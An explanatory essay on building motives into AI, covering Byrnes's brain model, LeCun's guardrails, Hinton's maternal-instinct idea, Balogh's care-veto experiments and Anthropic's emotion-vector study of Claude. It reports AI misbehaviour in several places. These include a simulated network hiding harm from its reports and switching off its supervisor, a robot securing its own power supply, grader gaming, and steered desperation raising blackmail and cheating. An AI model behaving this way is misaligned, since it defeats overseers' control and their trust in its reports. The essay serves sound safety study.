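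Suppose a wasp stings a child who is in the shed wearing a blue shirt. The pain sets off the alarm without help from the cortex. The predictor's error is the alarm (1 if it happened, 0 if not) minus its prediction, which is the sum of its active connections. Each active connection then changes by 0.4 times the error. The numbers are invented, but the learning rule is standard.

| Day | What the child notices | Alarm | Prediction | "Shed" connection afterwards | "Shirt" connection afterwards |
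|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shed and shirt | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Shirt | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Shed and shirt | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Shirt | 0 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The shed becomes a strong predictor of alarm, while the shirt loses its influence on days when nothing happens. The brainstem still has no concept of a shed. It receives one signal that alarm is likely, and it can respond as it would to the sting itself. The child's heart now races at the thought of the shed, or when a parent says the ball is in there.

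This means that a thought can be rewarding or punishing in itself. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates why this is useful with the example of someone who sees a large spider and shuts their eyes. If only the sight of the spider were punishing, the punishment would stop, and the person would eventually learn not to worry about a nearby spider they can't see. A predictor that also responds to the belief that the spider is there keeps the punishment going. The disadvantage is that the prediction helps to produce the alarm it predicts, so the fear can persist after the danger has gone.

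### Attention decides what the lesson is about

If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor could learn to trigger alarm at the thought of Taylor Swift. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, uses this example and proposes that involuntary attention prevents the mistake. In his account, the brainstem turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces the cortex to process what the eyes see, which ends the daydream. The predictor learns while the person attends to real visual input and hardly learns while they imagine or remember something. It therefore learns to trigger alarm at spiders, webs and a certain corner of the basement.

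An itch captures attention in a similar way, starting with a sensation in the skin, and a worry can do so without any new event. Byrnes thinks anxiety partly counteracts wishful thinking by holding people's attention on unpleasant thoughts they would otherwise avoid, including thoughts of a friend's suffering.

Simon thought motivation affects learning only by controlling attention. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem controls attention but also supplies rewards and adjusts how fast the predictors learn. A designer who copied only the rewards might get an agent that learns the wrong lessons from them. This part of the model is tentative. Byrnes suspects that neurons using the chemical acetylcholine are involved but says he doesn't know the details.

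### Sympathy and approval

Other people's feelings pose a harder version of the shed problem, since no sense organ detects them. Byrnes's account of how the brain responds to them has four steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". Predictors extend this to people who aren't present.
2. For a fraction of a second, that signal turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations.
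3. The cortex fills the gap with feelings it associates with the other person. Predictors that learned from one's own pain and pleasure now respond to these.
4. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the result as the other person's feeling and turns it into a reward or a punishment.

Two further quantities set the size and sign of that reward. One runs from "enemy" to "friend". The other is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple version would be

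reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose the wasp stings someone else, whose pleasure drops to −0.5. If the child's arousal is 1 and the victim is a friend, with friendship at 0.8, the child's reward is −0.4, so the child wants the pain to stop. If the victim is an enemy, with friendship at −0.8, the reward is +0.4. For an unimportant stranger, with arousal at 0.1 and friendship at 0.2, it is only −0.01. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would weaken all their social rewards but leave hunger at full strength.

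In 2025 he divided the rewards from this circuit into four kinds.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes argues that the desire for approval comes from the same brain circuit that makes people feel pleasure at a friend's happiness. This circuit responds strongly to eye contact, and a person who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. You therefore often feel this pleasure when you are the cause of your friend's happiness, and so you learn to want admiration.

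Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 2*, traces much of human life to this reward, including pride, helpfulness, fashion and the wish to follow rules. People can also get a little of it by imagining how they look to others, which he guesses some do 10,000 times a day. This may be why people hesitate to break a rule even when nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this hesitation to the unease of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. He thinks the hesitation may be very small, which matters if a designer hopes a machine will behave well when unobserved.

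One reader objected that approval can't explain how people started punishing rule-breakers, because nobody would admire the first person to do it. Byrnes replied that ordinary quarrels could have come first. For example, when two sisters who want different dinners get angry with each other, onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about. Someone can then show their values by getting angry at a rule-breaker.

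Byrnes says he is less confident in the more specific parts of his theory. He regards the predictors and the division of the brain as solid, and the social circuit as speculative.

### Copy the social drives, or invent new ones?

A programmer who builds a machine on these principles has to replace the steering subsystem with something. One option is to copy the human social drives without their worst parts. In the formula above, the programmer could keep friendship above zero for everyone, so that the machine never enjoyed anyone's suffering. Byrnes thinks the machine could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

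However, removing spite might damage sympathy. The machine would recognise other people's feelings with predictors trained on its own, so a machine that had never felt spite might misread a spiteful person. Byrnes now thinks designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. Nautilus' *No, You Can’t Feel Sorry for Everyone* claims more broadly that love of one's own group and hatred of outsiders have the same biological basis, so eliminating the hatred could weaken the love. That is a weaker reason for pessimism about machines, because a programmer can change the sign of one term without undoing a shared evolutionary history.

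The two friendly rewards, sympathy and the desire for approval, can both cause harm. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, but people can relieve that feeling by looking away as well as by helping. Sympathy also favours making people happy against their will, for instance by slipping an antidepressant into someone's drink. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually stops people from doing this. But that desire also encourages flattery, blame-dodging and competition for credit, and it leads powerful people to surround themselves with flunkies. A designer who copies a weaker version of one drive may therefore remove a check on another.

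The other option is to design motives for the machine's particular job. A company could reward a machine for increasing a bank balance, and Byrnes expects this to work well until the machine becomes clever enough to hack the bank. A drive to do whatever its supervisor wants would be more useful, but nobody knows how to program one. Byrnes points out that the supervisor's wishes are a learned concept, like the shed.

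### LeCun's fixed costs and trainable critic

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a design for an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. The agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward.

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" module proposes a series of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
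4. A cost module scores each predicted state.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, and the agent carries them out.

The cost of a state s has two parts, which LeCun (2022) sets out in lecture slides. Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, it is

C(s) = [IC₁(s) + IC₂(s) + …] + [TC₁(s) + TC₂(s) + …]

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which the designer fixes permanently. In a robot they would penalize excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and a low battery, the counterparts of pain, fear and hunger. LeCun also suggests rewarding curiosity, human company, praise and the sight of human joy. The TC terms make up a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. If a hot stove has burned the robot, the critic can assign a high cost to approaching one. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that culture, norms and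 other people would influence the agent through the critic.

LeCun concludes that such machines will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. In his account, pain corresponds to an intrinsic cost, and fear corresponds to the critic's prediction of such a cost.

This resembles Byrnes's model, in which learned predictors also anticipate the signals of a fixed system. But LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. More importantly, LeCun's paper doesn't explain how a fixed cost could respond to a learned concept. A cost for low battery charge is easy to write because a gauge measures the charge. No gauge measures human joy, so the agent's perception module has to learn to represent it, and the fixed cost would need some way to connect to that representation. Byrnes proposes his learned predictors as a solution to this problem.

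### What a guardrail can catch

LeCun has since put more emphasis on safety. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents the approach as a way to make AI "steerable and safe", and LeCun (2026) describes "guardrail objectives" that act as safety constraints on the agent's search for a plan. In 2025, responding to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts, LeCun called such objectives the machine equivalent of animal drives. His examples, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, include two broad objectives, subservience to humans and empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

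For example, a robot might have to carry a knife across a kitchen. Its task penalty is the time it takes in seconds, and its guardrail adds a penalty of 1,000 times the predicted chance of hurting someone.

| Plan | Seconds | Predicted chance of injury | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across | 5 | 2% | 25 |
| Go around the table | 9 | 0.01% | 9.1 |
| Wait for the room to empty | 20 | 0% | 20 |

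The robot goes around the table. If the designer made the guardrail a strict limit of zero, the robot would wait. Either way, it can reject a dangerous plan that never came up in training, and the designer can add a new rule without retraining it. Both are advantages over a system that produces actions without considering their results, which LeCun called "a very bad way to produce an action" in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported.

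But the guardrail applies to predictions. If the world model fails to detect a child behind the counter, it will predict no danger on the straight path, and the robot will take that path at a cost of 5. LeCun's design also allows the agent to save time by training a fast policy to imitate its planned actions. When the agent uses that policy alone, it doesn't search for plans or check them against the guardrail. To rely on the guardrail in an emergency, a designer would have to check the fast policy's actions too, much as shields block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning.

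In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects to the innate drives themselves, arguing that hunger, pain and curiosity all give a machine reasons to escape control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to charm them into doing so or to secure its own power supply. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI lacks the urge to dominate because it never evolved a survival instinct. Building in hunger and pain weakens that argument, since they give the machine something to protect.

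LeCun's paper describes the costs meant to make the agent kind in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the labels, and the designer freezes the network inside the cost module. Such a network could give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds, on a permanent drip of heroin, thanking the machine. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Hibbard's smiling faces. Planning makes the problem worse, because an agent that searches widely for low-cost plans will tend to find ones the network scores wrongly. The critic can also misjudge plans unlike those in its training data.

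LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but immutability also preserves any error the designer makes. His case is therefore strongest for rules that a machine can check with fairly simple measurements, such as the speed of an arm near a person. He has not yet said what the intrinsic cost would measure for empathy and subservience.

### What the brain evidence supports

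Marblestone collects several findings that fit Byrnes's division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found disproportionately many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had produced many special-purpose circuits there and a more uniform learning system elsewhere, though a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and separate circuits that control mating.

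Songbirds provide the best evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised version. These error signals drop when the bird sings to a potential mate, so it stops practising while it performs. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of a learning centre. This fits the idea of many separate predictors, each with its own training signal.

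None of this tests the proposed social circuit. Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons for "friend" and "enemy". He cites experiments in which rats freed only the trapped rats they were friendly towards, but notes that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks.

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, reject the division because they think the cortex contains modules that evolved for particular kinds of thinking. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would give the cortex useful abilities from the start. Newborns' skills seem to support both views, but Byrnes answers that the brainstem may produce much of what newborns do. He says that a few neuroscientists agree with him, a few disagree, and a great many have never considered the question. If the cortex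 has innate social knowledge, even a perfect copy of the reward circuits would leave out part of what makes people kind.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues, against Byrnes, that empathy needs no special circuit, because a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will naturally extend the dislike to the pain of others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta, and that a learned dislike fades if no punishment follows. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, seeing a partner's hunger was not enough to make agents help. This favours Byrnes, though the agents were very simple.

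Some research also supports the idea that people learn norms through approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules. Byrnes's theory doesn't require such mechanisms, since a general desire for approval would lead people to learn whatever rules their friends admire.

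### The same drives can produce different goals

The CoinRun agents were rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the right. Byrnes's theory implies that people with the same innate social circuit can similarly develop different goals. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts when she glimpses someone at a distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her social circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than she wants others to be happy. Someone with the same circuit but different reactions could become more compassionate and care less about status. A designer who correctly built this circuit into a machine would still have to manage the machine's attention and experience.

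Byrnes has a partial answer to the problem of mistaken goals. A brain never stops learning, so a desire that no longer leads to reward fades. If a CoinRun agent kept learning after its training ended, it would eventually find that reaching the right-hand wall brings no reward without the coin. But this correction comes only after the mistake, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible. Continued learning can also make a good motive worse. Someone who finds sympathy painful may learn to avoid hospitals, or to think of the patients as less than human, and each success in avoiding the pain reinforces the habit.

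Inspecting the machine's goals directly might catch such changes. Byrnes supports research on this but doubts that it can be enough. The machine's model of the world might have millions of unlabelled entries, and it would keep changing as the machine learned. A developer that repeatedly paused to check it could lose to a competitor that didn't.

### Language models have a different history

Today's leading AI systems don't have this structure. A language model first learns by predicting human text, and has no counterpart to a steering subsystem at that stage. Rewards come later in training, and the model's connections normally stay fixed once people start using it. Marblestone accepts that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory is of little use for AI safety.

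Byrnes replies that language models won't be enough. He argues that they get most of their ability from imitating people, which also explains why they usually follow instructions sensibly. He thinks this reliance on imitation also prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually turn to machines that learn more as brains do. He compares current models to workers who need someone to keep assigning them tasks. The models' rapid progress during 2026 counts against this forecast, though it doesn't settle whether they can run a large project for years without help.

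His warning about rewards may apply sooner than the forecast suggests, because developers now use more reinforcement learning on top of imitation. The late version of o3 that broke its promises to suit the grader was trained this way. As more of a model's behaviour comes from reward, its developers can rely less on habits it learned from human text.

LeCun's guardrails could also be used with language models. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses models that write many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. A developer could add fixed rules at that step. These would work well when a program can check them, as with a ban on deleting files. But to enforce a rule against harming people, the second network would have to predict what happens after someone acts on the answer.

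## Hinton's maternal instinct: parental care as a model for more capable machines

Byrnes and LeCun each propose a set of built-in drives, while Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, puts his hopes in one, a mother's care for her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton presented the idea that August at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks people will fail if they try to dominate machines smarter than they are. The only model he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby".

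### Five claims in one argument

Hinton's argument combines five claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right:

1. Machines will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Such machines will try to survive and gain control, whatever their other goals.
3. Babies show that a less intelligent being can steer a more intelligent one.
4. Developers can give a machine the care that makes this possible.
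5. A caring machine won't want to remove its care.

Hinton still holds the first two. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with people's well-being. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that two months later he saw a "significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity.

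The third claim is true in a narrow sense. Crying gets a baby fed, but the baby doesn't choose its food, its doctor or the country it lives in. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts the caring mother with an obedient assistant. A mother does what she thinks is good for the baby, so people in the baby's position would give up most decisions.

Asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, Hinton answered, "Not really." He has since said more about how developers might do it. TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026) announced that his Vienna Gödel Lecture of 23 October 2026 would reframe the problem of coexisting with superintelligent AI. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) reports that he called for curated training data, so that an AI first learns what good behaviour is, and for people to nurture its care and regulate it. A disposition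 learned from selected examples is not a biological instinct, so the analogy is mainly about what care does and less about its origin.

In support of the fifth claim, Hinton said in 2025 that most caring machines would keep their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die". This is Yudkowsky's argument that an agent judges plans by the goals it already has. But a machine with a distorted form of care would refuse correction for the same reason.

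The argument also covers only deliberate changes. If a machine revises its own code 1,000 times, and each revision has a 0.1% chance of accidentally damaging its care, the care has a 37% chance of surviving all of them. Hinton seems to share this worry. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that, three days before the Vienna lecture, he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code.

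### What switches on a mother's care

A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids newborn pups and may attack them. Near the end of pregnancy, her progesterone falls while her oestrogen and prolactin rise, and labour releases oxytocin in her brain. Soon after the birth, she licks the pups, carries strays back to the nest and crouches over them to nurse. In 1972, Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt pumped blood from new mothers into virgin females, which then began to care for pups in about 15 hours instead of the usual several days.

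Hormones speed up this change but aren't essential to it. Virgin rats that live with a constant supply of young pups start to care for them after about a week, even if they are male or have no ovaries.

Much of the control of parental care lies in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found that killing a group of neurons there impaired care in both male and female mice. Virgin males normally attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons with light, the males groomed them instead. The laboratory later found that one pool of these neurons promotes grooming, another makes the mouse work harder to reach pups, and a third reduces its interest in other adults. A designer could therefore copy only part of parental care and build a machine that seeks people out but can't look after them.

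The preoptic neurons respond to signs of a baby, such as a pup's smell and ultrasonic calls. These signs can mislead a parent. For example, a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood. This is another case of a simpler creature influencing the behavior of a more capable one. Chatbot users already invent emergencies to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give, and a machine with a stronger urge to help could be easier to exploit this way.

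### Where mother and baby disagree

A mother's care also has limits. Hamster mothers often eat some of their litter. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb in the first hours after birth and butts other lambs away. At least one in ten human mothers becomes depressed after giving birth, which can make it harder to respond to the baby. Care fades as the young grow up. A mother rat, for example, stops nursing after about four weeks.

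Even a healthy mother's interests differ from her baby's, as the biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974. Suppose another week of milk improves the baby's prospects by B and reduces those of the mother's future offspring by C. She is equally related to all her young, so selection favours mothers that stop nursing once B falls below C. A baby shares only half its genes, on average, with a full sibling, so selection favours babies that keep demanding milk until B falls below C/2. If B is 6 and C is 10, the baby demands milk and the mother refuses.

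Mothers have evolved ways to resist their babies' demands as well as to respond to them. Maternal care has persisted because babies carry their mothers' genes. An AI system has no such stake in people, and in a competitive market, systems that devote fewer resources to people's welfare might spread faster.

| In mammals | Possible machine counterpart | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones switch care on around birth | Early training | Later training may weaken it |
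| Preoptic neurons turn a baby's signals into action | A reward function or a rule about actions | Nobody has a reliable measure of human welfare |
| Cries, calls and smells | Requests, cameras, medical data | People and other machines can fake them |
| Recognition of the mother's own young | A definition of whom to protect | It has to cover people whose interests conflict |
| Weaning | None | People would never outgrow the machine |
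| Shared genes | None | Developers have to supply the reason for care |

### A network that has to be a child first

Yoshida and Man got agents to help a partner by adding part of the partner's drive to the agents' own. A large enough selfish reward can therefore outweigh care. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a design in which care comes before the agent's own reward, however large that reward grows. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, so in the experiments a "mother" network trains a "child" network to care for other people and then leaves.

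The people live in a tiny simulated world. At each step, someone may ask for water, and the child network has two steps to bring it. The water may be poisoned, but the network can swap it for clean water. Serving clean water earns a "thanks" reward of 3. The network can also do a task of its own for a separate reward, or do a faster version that adds 1 to that reward but removes the chance to help.

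A care score, g, rates each action by the worst harm to another person that the network would have to accept after taking it. No harm scores 1, leaving someone thirsty past the deadline scores 0.2, and poisoning scores 0. The network may take only actions with

g ≥ ½

and picks whichever of these brings it the most reward. If no action scores that high, it has to take the one with the highest score. For example, someone may be waiting with two steps left when the water is poisoned.

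| Action | Score for immediate harm | Score looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 |

Doing the ordinary task now harms nobody immediately, but it leaves only one step, which isn't enough to both swap the water and serve it. So the only action allowed now is swapping the water.

Balogh calls this rule a veto and shows why a penalty can't replace it. If the penalty for neglecting someone is c, the network will choose its own task once the reward for that task exceeds 3 + c. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold is 1,003. Multiplying the value of harmful actions by a small fraction also fails. If the fraction is 0.01, a one-off reward of about 3,400 is enough to make the network do harm. A penalty works only if the designer knows how large the network's rewards can get. If the values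 the network assigns to different actions always lie between −M and M, the penalty has to exceed 2M.

Balogh also proves that a network won't learn to care by accident. If neither its reward nor its other training signals depend on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour even when the researcher swaps the labels for harm and help. A network without a care score could detect that people were thirsty but still neglected them.

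### How the mother network teaches

During training, the mother network checks each action the child network proposes. If the action is harmful, the mother network ends that line of play, so the child network earns nothing more from it, and carries out the right action itself. With this method, the child network learned after very few mistakes. A mother network that corrected mistakes but let play continue did worse, because the child network could keep the reward from its own task and also be rewarded for the mother network's help, which left it no incentive to help anyone.

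The mother network also has to evaluate actions that the child network never chooses. When Balogh trained it only on what the child network did, its measured error was about one in a million, but its error across all possible situations and actions was 13–27%.

### What survived after the mother left

In the main test, which Balogh planned in advance, the child network trained in a world with two people and then moved to one with four. Over five runs, Balogh raised the reward for the network's own task from 2 to 60 while the network kept learning. The care score never allowed an action it should have blocked, and harm stayed at the lowest possible level.

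Balogh then let another voice, which always reported that everything was fine, influence the care score. The score still blocked the actions it should when this voice had up to 37.5% of the influence. At 40%, protection failed after 27 steps. Noticeable harm began only hundreds of steps later, so an inspector who waited for it would have found the fault late.

Another experiment let further learning change the network's internal representations. Balogh trained the network to treat a harmless and a harmful remark as more alike, but accepted an update only if the network could still make every required care judgement by a safe margin. In one run, this rule rejected 72 of 120 updates entirely. The protected networks then completed all 270 speaking tasks without saying the harmful word. They made the same choices as an exact safety shield, without consulting a model of the world at every step.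 They earned about a third of the reward that an unrestricted network earned.

An earlier planned test failed. Two of its criteria were badly chosen, and one required less harm than was achievable in the test's world. But one of the five runs also went wrong because its care score measured only immediate harm. The network kept doing its own task beside poisoned water until it was too late to help.

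### What the guarantees leave out

Balogh tested what happens when the network can hide harm. A child network whose care score was learned from reports hid harm on nearly every step. It caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while its reports showed none. A network that learned from people's actual condition caused no avoidable harm. In the simulation, Balogh can give the network access to that condition, but a real machine has to infer it from evidence that someone may have falsified.

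The guarantees also depend on a complete description of the situations that matter, of which the water world has 27 types. When Balogh allowed two people to ask at once, the old care scores permitted unsafe actions, because one remaining step is enough to serve one person but not two. The network is given this description, whereas a language model would first have to work out from a conversation who needs help and what would harm them.

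The experiments give some support to Hinton's fourth claim, because a network's skill at its own task and its care for others can have separate sources. They don't show a weaker parent raising a stronger child, since Balogh didn't measure whether the child network became more capable than the mother network. They also leave the fifth claim untested, because the designer protects the veto and the network has no opportunity to remove it.

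One result even counts against the idea. When Balogh let the child network switch off the mother network during training, it did so if the reward for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. With a reward of 3 for helping and 6 for its own task, it switched the mother network off frequently in all five runs. The care score protected the people in the simulation but not the mother network supervising the child.

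The veto also differs from maternal care. Hunger or fear sometimes overrides a rat's care for her pups, whereas Balogh's rule gives care absolute priority. The rule addresses the problem Hinton raised, but its mechanism is closer to shielding than to anything in the hypothalamus.

### Frog, Toad and mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, researchers discovered mirror neurons, cells in macaque brains that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Many scientists think these cells contribute to empathy, though how much is in dispute. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for something similar in very small artificial networks.

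The networks learned to choose moves for Frog in a game with a partner, Toad. Either player can run out of energy on rough ground and get stuck. The game advances only if both players advance, so helping Toad usually helps Frog. Wyrick trained 50 versions of the network on about six million game positions, each labelled with the best move.

To find mirror-like neurons, Wyrick measured how much each neuron's activity rose when Frog was in distress and how much it rose when Toad was, then used the smaller increase as the neuron's score. A neuron that responded to only one of them therefore scored low. In a network with two layers of 17 neurons, one neuron's average activity was about 0.003 when neither was in distress, about 0.04 or more when only one was, and 0.13 when both were.

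Wyrick then followed the strongest connections from these neurons to the network's moves. One route, fed almost entirely by mirror-like neurons, led to "leap", which gets Frog away from rough ground. A second route, fed by neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress, led to "help". A third combined both kinds of neuron and also led to "help". So a shared response to distress wasn't enough to favour helping, and the network also needed information about which player was in trouble, as Byrnes's theory of sympathy would predict.

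The resemblance to mirror neurons may come partly from the game's design. The game marks distress with the number 9 for both players, so a neuron that detects a 9 would respond to either player's distress. The labels also specified when the network should help, so the result is weak evidence that empathy emerged and motivated the helping. Wyrick inferred the routes from connection strengths. A stronger test would be to switch off the mirror-like neurons and see whether the network helps less.

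The mirror-like pattern peaked early in training and then declined as the network got better at the game. If larger networks behave the same way, a developer who found signs of shared distress early in training could not assume they would last.

### Can a machine care without a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the physiology behind maternal care, such as the hormones that prepare a mother's brain. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would feel what a mother feels, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could protect people reliably. Virgin rats can learn to care for young without the hormones of pregnancy, and adoptive parents care for children they never carried. Balogh's networks, which have no bodies, prioritize another person's need over their own reward.

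Thagard's objection is stronger as a point about reliability. In mammals, hormones, smell, touch and reward all support care, so it can survive the loss of one of them, whereas a machine whose care depends on one learned score has no backup. Hinton answers doubts about feeling with a bolder claim than his proposal needs. According to the abstract of the Gödel Lecture, he sees no reason why AI systems can't have subjective experiences. His proposal works without this claim because control depends on how the machine acts.

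Other critics object to the word "maternal". In Rogelberg's account, Hinton would give AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", including a mother's willingness to care for her baby whatever the sacrifice. These critics see this as a stereotype because it treats self-sacrifice as part of women's nature and leaves out fathers. The proposal does not depend on the stereotype. Male mice have the same preoptic neurons as females and often look after their own pups, and in some monkeys, such as titis, fathers carry the infants most of the time. "Parental care" would fit the biology better, and Balogh simply uses "care".

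The stereotype could also mislead engineers. Those who see a mother's love as automatic and unlimited may not think to test for the ways real parents fail, such as favouring their own young or giving up under stress.

### Care that makes people dependent

At the Ai4 conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has very little agency, and people cared for by a machine might likewise lose the ability to run their own lives, even if the machine kept everyone safe.

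The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement and compares its victims to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. He mainly worries that people will lose practical knowledge. Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that they could also lose the ability to care about things. In this view, caring is a set of skills that people keep only through practice. They have to notice what matters to them, put it into words, commit themselves without knowing the outcome, and make and keep promises to each other. If an AI system drafts someone's difficult letter to a friend, that person misses a chance to work out what they want to say.

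Rousse defends care as a model for AI by pointing out that good parents don't do everything for their children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes caregiving as support for another person's growing independence, and the writer Brian Christian notes that carers often act against what someone wants in the moment for their long-term good. A machine that cared in this way might refuse to write a letter for someone and ask them a few questions instead.

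But this reply gives the machine more power over people. It would have to decide when to ignore a request for someone's own good, and a wrong decision would be hard to challenge if the machine were much more intelligent than any person. Parents face this problem for a limited time, because most children grow up to be about as capable as their parents, but Hinton expects the gap between people and machines to widen.

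Rousse's case is a philosophical argument and does not measure what happens to people who rely on AI. The argument still reveals a gap in Balogh's design, which always counts failing to bring water in time as harm. The care score doesn't account for someone who would be better off learning to fetch water themselves. A designer could add lost abilities to the list of harms, but would then have to decide how much thirst to allow so that the person can learn.

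## Emotion representations in a language model: Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude

Hinton, Byrnes and LeCun want developers to build some part of animal motivation into machines. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead looked for emotions in a model that nobody had designed to have any. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to human emotions and affect what the model does. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks.

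Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude uses the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of people influenced by an emotion, where internal representations of emotion concepts help produce the behaviour. The study doesn't claim that the model feels anything. A pattern could also fit this definition without affecting attention, whereas a mouse's fear does affect its attention.

### Why a text predictor would represent emotions

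To predict what people write, a language model has to learn how emotions affect them. A desperate character, for example, makes choices that a calm one wouldn't. Training therefore favours representations of emotion even if no programmer planned them.

Developers then train the model to write the part of an assistant, here a character called Claude. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. A model that works this way does more than the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 footnote, which only retrieves a human reaction from literature.

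By the same reasoning, a model should also represent hunger, tiredness and discomfort. Sofroniew and colleagues chose emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or concern but rarely claim to have a body. (There are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.)

### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

At each point in a text, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers wanted to know how that list changes with emotion.

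1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding".
2. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.
3. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
4. They averaged the activity over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
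5. They removed the main patterns of variation that they also found in emotionally neutral text.

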